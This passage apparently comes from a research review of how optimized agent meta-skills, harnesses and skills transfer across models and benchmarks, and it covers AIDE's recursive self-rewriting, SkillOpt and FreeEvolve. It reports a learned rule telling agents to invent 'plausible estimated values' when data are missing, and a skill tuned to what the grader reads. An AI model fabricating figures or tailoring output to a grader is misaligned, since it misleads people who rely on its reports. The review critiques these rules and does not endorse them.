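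|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano, BrowseComp-Plus | 7.7 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano, VitaBench | 9.5 | 8.3 | 7.1 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, BrowseComp-Plus | 7.1 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, VitaBench | 9.5 | 9.5 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| Average | 8.5 | 6.4 | 5.5 | 2.5 |

A meta-skill kept about three quarters of its gain with another model, two thirds on another task, and under a third when both changed. All twelve transfers produced gains, but these results aren't independent, because all the gains in a row are measured against the same initial meta-skill's score. If that score was low by chance, every gain in the row would look larger.

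The test sets had 168 questions for BrowseComp-Plus and 84 tasks for VitaBench, and the scores are consistent with a single run of each. If we treat the tasks as independent, each transfer average has a standard error of just under 3 points. The gains after one change are therefore fairly convincing, but the gain after both changes is compatible with zero. In the four cases where both changed, using the meta-skills led to only two to five more solved tasks than using the initial meta-skill.

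Extra computation may account for part of the gains. Averaged over four benchmarks, the cost of a test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from $1.14 with the initial meta-skill to $2.12 with refined ones. Added checks and retries make more calls to the model, and a comparison at equal cost would separate the effect of those calls from that of better design. The experiments also didn't include a meta-skill rewritten without data, so some of the advice in the refined ones could have come from general knowledge. The same model designed the team and played every role in it, so when a meta-skill lost some of its value with another model, either the team's design or its work could have been the cause.

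Practising on several benchmarks did not clearly help. When Lin and colleagues refined one meta-skill on practice questions from four benchmarks together, GPT-5.4-Nano scored 20.8% on BrowseComp-Plus. It scored 27.4% after practice on that benchmark alone and 19.6% with the initial meta-skill. The scores in the three other combinations changed by about a point or less.

### The contents of one meta-skill

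The text of a meta-skill gives some idea of why it might or might not transfer. Lin and colleagues print one that DeepSeek-V4-Flash refined on DeepResearchBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades long research reports for qualities such as comprehensiveness and insight. It came from the same process as the meta-skills in the transfer test but was not one of them. Its advice falls roughly into three kinds.

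| Kind of content | Examples |
|---|---|
| General method | Check each agent's output against a written specification; name the missing items when asking for a retry; keep the best attempt if every retry fails |
| Domain knowledge | Define the scope of the report, research up to four aspects in parallel, then combine them in one final step |
| Facts about the test | Give each analytical part at least 4,000 tokens and the whole job at least 20,000; fill in every requested field |

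The general advice could help on almost any job that several agents share. The plan for a report would suit many research questions but not a train booking, where each step may depend on the one before. The minimum lengths would mostly waste tokens outside this benchmark. These minimums may reflect the grader's preferences or this model's tendency to write too little, and we can't tell which from the text alone.

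One rule about missing data could do harm elsewhere. An agent that can't find an exact figure must supply "plausible estimated values" and may not report that the data are unavailable. This might well earn a higher score from a grader that rewards complete reports, but people who relied on the figures would not want it. The meta-skill that the same model refined on hard mathematics problems has nearly the opposite rule. An agent that can't establish what a term means must stop and answer "Unknown" to avoid making something up. Both texts grew from the same initial meta-skill, and the optimizer had instructions to look for general principles and avoid task-specific fixes.

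A reader can't tell from the texts which of these rules raised the scores. Piao and colleagues had a language model rate finished skills by their text alone, and its preferences matched the test results in 86% of pairs. But its predictions for single edits had a rank correlation with the real effects of 0.39 on one benchmark and about zero on another. Removing one kind of advice at a time and rerunning the agents would be more informative.

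### How different the new settings were

It is hard to judge in advance how far apart two domains are for a meta-skill. The evolution skill from ARC-AGI-2 gained only 0.8 points on ARC-AGI-3, although the two benchmarks seem closely related, while the one from bank customer service gained 9.3. BrowseComp-Plus and VitaBench both require an agent to satisfy several conditions at once, although they look very different. Advice on keeping track of conditions could help with both, even if it would not help with writing a faster program.

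The evidence is strongest for the smallest shift, to new tasks from a benchmark that was used to develop the method. FreeEvolve's comparison with the no-data rewrite makes it likely that experience contributed to those gains. There is also evidence that methods still help when only the domain or only the model changes, but most of it comes from single runs, and the Terminal-Bench results suggest there will be exceptions. Nobody has yet shown a reliable benefit when both change substantially.

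Even the largest shifts left much of the setting unchanged. The improver could nearly always practise on tasks from the new benchmark, or the same software still built and ran the agents. A program or a grading model supplied the scores in every case. Tao and colleagues restrict their method to domains where rewards can be computed reliably, which excludes much of the work people might want agents to improve at.

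## Improved harnesses used by other models

A meta-skill that still helps with a new model is an example of improver transfer. To test product transfer, researchers instead run a finished harness or skill unchanged with another model or on other tasks. Papers seem to report product transfer more often, probably because testing it only requires running the finished agent again, whereas testing improver transfer requires a new search.

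Product transfer doesn't establish improver transfer, because a good recipe can travel without the cook. Let $h$ be the starting harness, $h_M$ the harness an improver produced while working with model $M$, and $\bar r$ the average score on held-out tasks. With another model $M'$, the gain from product transfer is

$$P=\bar r(M',h_M)-\bar r(M',h)$$

To measure improver transfer, let the learned improver $I$ build a harness $I(M')$ for the new model, and compare it with the harness that the original improver $I_0$ builds:

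$$L=\bar r\big(M',I(M')\big)-\bar r\big(M',I_0(M')\big)$$

The improver never runs in the first measurement, so one lucky idea or a copied published design could make $P$ large. A good improver may write a different harness for each model, so $L$ could be large even if $P$ is zero.

### AIDE with three developers' models

The distinction is harder to apply when the product is a program that searches for improvements. AIDE uses a language model to write, run and revise code until it has spent its budget. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), one version of AIDE rewrote another. The version proposing the changes, which people had developed over two years, ran on Claude Opus 4.7. Each rewritten version used Gemini 3 Flash to work on practice problems on a fixed dollar budget. It replaced the previous best only if its solutions scored higher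 on hidden data. In eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven.

They then ran the first and final versions with Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at $20 per run. On ALE-Bench, a set of optimization problems from programming contests, all three models did better with the final version. Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 with the final version, while the more expensive Fable 5 scored 1796 with the first. The gains were smaller on MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. Fable 5 was the strongest model there, and its scores with the two versions were within one standard error of each other.

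Some of the other tests also used a different model. This table gives the scores on four benchmarks that the search did not use, mostly with smaller budgets. Each row has its own scale.

| Benchmark | Model | First version | Version 47 | Final version | Human-developed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | Gemini 3 Flash | 1536 | 1713 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
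| FML-Bench (machine-learning research) | GPT-5.4 | 15.0 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

On FML-Bench, where both the tasks and the model's developer were new, the final version still scored 4.9 points higher than the first, with a standard error of about 1 on each score. The tasks were not entirely unfamiliar, because the practice problems had included machine-learning engineering. Weather forecasting was further from the practice problems, but that benchmark has only one task, which each version attempted three times.

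These gains may have transferred between different developers' models partly because the first version had a fault that would hurt any model. It pasted every earlier attempt into each new prompt, so its prompts kept growing. On ALE-Bench with the larger budget, 48 of its runs ended early because the prompt no longer fitted in the model's context window. The final version uses a short summary instead, and by the end of a run its prompts were typically about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench and seven times shorter on MLE-Bench. Shorter prompts also cost less, so a fixed dollar budget covers more attempts.

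The final version also alternates between five strategies for writing solutions and regularly tries a different strategy on its best solution so far. Srikanth and colleagues don't know which changes produced the gains. Replaying showed that at least one of them, a rule meant to avoid picking a solution with a lucky score, never changed which solution was picked in the held-out runs.

The rewrites also changed a behaviour that the search hadn't scored. Srikanth and colleagues had the agents speed up kernels (small programs for graphics processors), then checked whether each speedup remained when the kernel ran inside a larger training program. The speedup mostly disappeared or the program crashed in 55% of 38 cases with the first version, compared with 32% with the final version.

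### Whether AIDE became better at improving agents

AIDE's gains on contest problems and machine learning are gains in task performance, and would count as improver transfer only if AIDE had also become better at revising agents. It might have, because one of the three groups of practice problems was harness engineering, in which AIDE improves another agent's prompts, context management and feedback loops. But Srikanth and colleagues combine the three groups into one score, which rose from 0.703 to 0.778, and none of the benchmarks in the table tests harness engineering.

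Srikanth and colleagues tested an intermediate version, AIDE 47, as an improver. In three runs, AIDE 47 proposed rewrites of its own code for 50 steps, and in three others, the human-developed version did so from the same starting point. The average final scores were 0.780 with AIDE 47 and 0.782 with the human-developed version. Scores reached their final range after about 20 steps with AIDE 47 and about 40 with the human-developed version, but the researchers consider three runs each too few to conclude that AIDE 47 was faster.

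The original search also ended at 0.778, so there may have been little room for either improver to show an advantage. AIDE 47 had beaten the human-developed version by about 200 points on ALE-Bench, but it showed no visible advantage as an improver. This would be evidence for the predictive claim if the test could rule out a useful difference, but it isn't precise enough to do so.

Neither the first nor the final version of AIDE was tested in this role, so the experiment can't show whether the rewrites made AIDE a better improver. A follow-up test could give both versions the same new harness-engineering problems, ideally with agents that run on a model neither version has worked with. This would take less compute, because each problem would need one ordinary AIDE run instead of a 50-step search.

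### Skills moved to smaller models

Experiments with SkillOpt, the method Yang and colleagues used to nearly double GPT-5.5's accuracy on spreadsheets, show more clearly the difference between a procedure and the model that carries it out. They gave skills developed for GPT-5.4 to two smaller versions of the same model. For comparison, they used SkillOpt to develop a skill for each smaller model from its own attempts. LiveMathematicianBench is a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions.

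| Benchmark | Model | No skill | Skill made for GPT-5.4 | Skill made for this model | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | GPT-5.4-mini | 36.1 | 45.5 | 47.5 | 82% |
| SpreadsheetBench | GPT-5.4-nano | 23.5 | 26.5 | 42.5 | 16% |
| LiveMathematicianBench | GPT-5.4-mini | 14.7 | 19.2 | 32.8 | 25% |
| LiveMathematicianBench | GPT-5.4-nano | 23.2 | 28.8 | 27.2 | 140% |

All four transfers helped, but the share of the gain that carried over varied widely. In the last row, the borrowed skill's lead over nano's own is only about two questions. On spreadsheets, nano gained 19 points from a skill made for it but only 3 from the one made for GPT-5.4. The 19-point gain shows that the method worked for nano and that nano could follow a skill, so weak agents' general failure to follow skills can't fully explain why the borrowed one helped so little.

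These scores depend on the setup. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPHSKILLEVO*, ran SkillOpt as a baseline for their own method. SkillOpt again raised nano's spreadsheet score, by 15.0 points, but nano scored 35.1% without a skill, nearly 12 points higher than in the original tests. A transferred gain of 3 points from a single skill is therefore weak evidence.

Yang and colleagues also moved skills between two harnesses, Codex and Claude Code, while keeping GPT-5.5 as the model. A spreadsheet skill developed in Codex raised the score in Claude Code from 22.1% to 81.8%, slightly above the 80.4% reached with a skill developed in Claude Code. A spreadsheet skill developed in Claude Code raised the score in Codex from 27.5% to 71.1%, compared with 85.0% for a skill developed in Codex. The mathematics skills transferred less well, adding 1.6 points in one direction and 12.8 in the other,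 compared with about 16 and 43 for skills developed in the harness where they were tested.

The spreadsheet skill's success probably depends partly on the grader. SkillOpt learned to write computed values into the cells, even when the request mentions formulas, because the grader reads the values. That rule helps with any harness or model as long as the same program scores the results. Yang and colleagues also point to more general advice in the skill, such as inspecting the workbook's structure before editing, which would be useful outside the benchmark.

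When they changed the benchmark instead, the gains were small. A skill developed on OlympiadBench raised scores on Omni-MATH, another set of competition problems, by 3.7 points for GPT-5.4, 1.8 for mini and 1.3 for nano. They didn't develop a skill on Omni-MATH for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the possible gain this skill achieved.

### Changing the improver instead

In a separate test, Yang and colleagues kept the task agent fixed and changed the model that wrote its skill. Mini and nano each used either GPT-5.5 or a copy of themselves as the improver, with the same rules for proposing and accepting edits. These are the gains in percentage points:

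| Benchmark | Task agent | GPT-5.5 as improver | Itself as improver | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.4 | 7.1 | 62% |
| SpreadsheetBench | GPT-5.4-nano | 19.0 | 11.9 | 63% |
| SearchQA (factual questions) | GPT-5.4-mini | 4.3 | 2.4 | 56% |
| SearchQA (factual questions) | GPT-5.4-nano | 19.0 | 14.1 | 74% |

The stronger improver did better every time, but the small models recovered 56 to 74% of its gains. This makes it unlikely that the method works only by passing GPT-5.5's knowledge down to weaker models. The same program rejected edits that didn't raise the validation score for both nano and GPT-5.5, so the result doesn't show that nano is over half as good an improver.

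The table also doesn't show that nano is a better improver than mini. Nano gained more from its own skills than mini did from its own on both benchmarks, but nano also gained more than mini from GPT-5.5's skills, so it may just have been easier to help.

### Combining several models' attempts

A skill may transfer better when it is developed from several models' attempts. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev et al., 2026) tested this on a benchmark of 382 workplace tasks. Skills were developed from records of either one model's attempts or several models' attempts, then tried across models. Skills from several models reached 73.1%, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for skills from a single model. Weaker models' attempts produced more transferable skills than stronger models' did, possibly because mistakes reveal more about what a procedure needs to include.

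Each run had the same number of records to learn from, so the number of records doesn't explain the difference. But the mixture drew on all the models, so it may have included attempts by the model that later used the skill. A stricter test would exclude that model's attempts from the mixture each time.

Belikova and colleagues compared five methods for revising skills and found that more diverse experience did not always help. All five used the same Qwen model on documents, spreadsheets and presentations. With more diverse experience, the gain on test tasks rose from −1.4 to 18.0 points for one method and from 0.4 to 8.3 for another. A third improved slightly, and the other two did worse than with narrow experience.

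Skills can also become too specialized for one kind of work. Belikova and colleagues developed two versions of a skill for handling PDF files, one for project managers and one for data scientists. The skill raised scores by 11.7 points on the project managers' tasks and 6.2 on the data scientists'. When they swapped the two versions, scores fell by 4.8 to 7.5 points. They explain that project managers use PDFs for work such as executive summaries, while data scientists extract data from them. The comparison covers one skill and two roles, so we can't infer how common such losses are. But it is another case in which a method for developing skills worked in both settings, while the skills it produced did not transfer between them.

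### Within one family or across several

Transfer to a smaller model from the same developer is a fairly easy test. The two models may share training data and tendencies, so advice that corrects one may well help the other. Yang and colleagues transferred skills only between models in the GPT-5.4 family. They had also developed skills for two Qwen models, so they could have tested GPT-5.4's skills on Qwen too.

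FreeEvolve also tested transfer within only one model family. Kong and colleagues took harnesses that their system had developed with Claude Opus and ran them unchanged with the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. The harnesses kept an average gain of 5.3 points, while the gains of several competing methods shrank or turned into losses on τ³-bench. Haiku had failed as an improver on τ³-bench, but it scored higher with the harness their system had built with Opus than with any of the others tested. Someone could therefore pay for an expensive model during development and use a cheaper one afterwards.

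In another part of their study, which covered more model families, Belikova and colleagues gave the same skills to 13 models from five developers, and the average gain was about 2.8 points. This figure somewhat overstates the gain because it uses whichever of two versions of the skills, one written by people and one by a language model, worked better for each model. The skills weren't developed from any model's attempts, so the result shows that general written advice can transfer between models but doesn't show whether a harness fitted to one model can.

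The AIDE experiment is therefore the strongest of these tests of transfer between model families. The search scored every version of the harness with a Google model, and the final version also helped an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model on ALE-Bench. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had proposed the rewrites, so of those two developers, only OpenAI had no model in the search. Harnesses don't always transfer this well between families. In Lehmann and Vahdati's grid games, GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse with Claude Sonnet 5's harnesses than with its own. Skill-MAS also transferred between families, but what it transferred was a written method for designing teams of agents, so each new model still had to design its own team.
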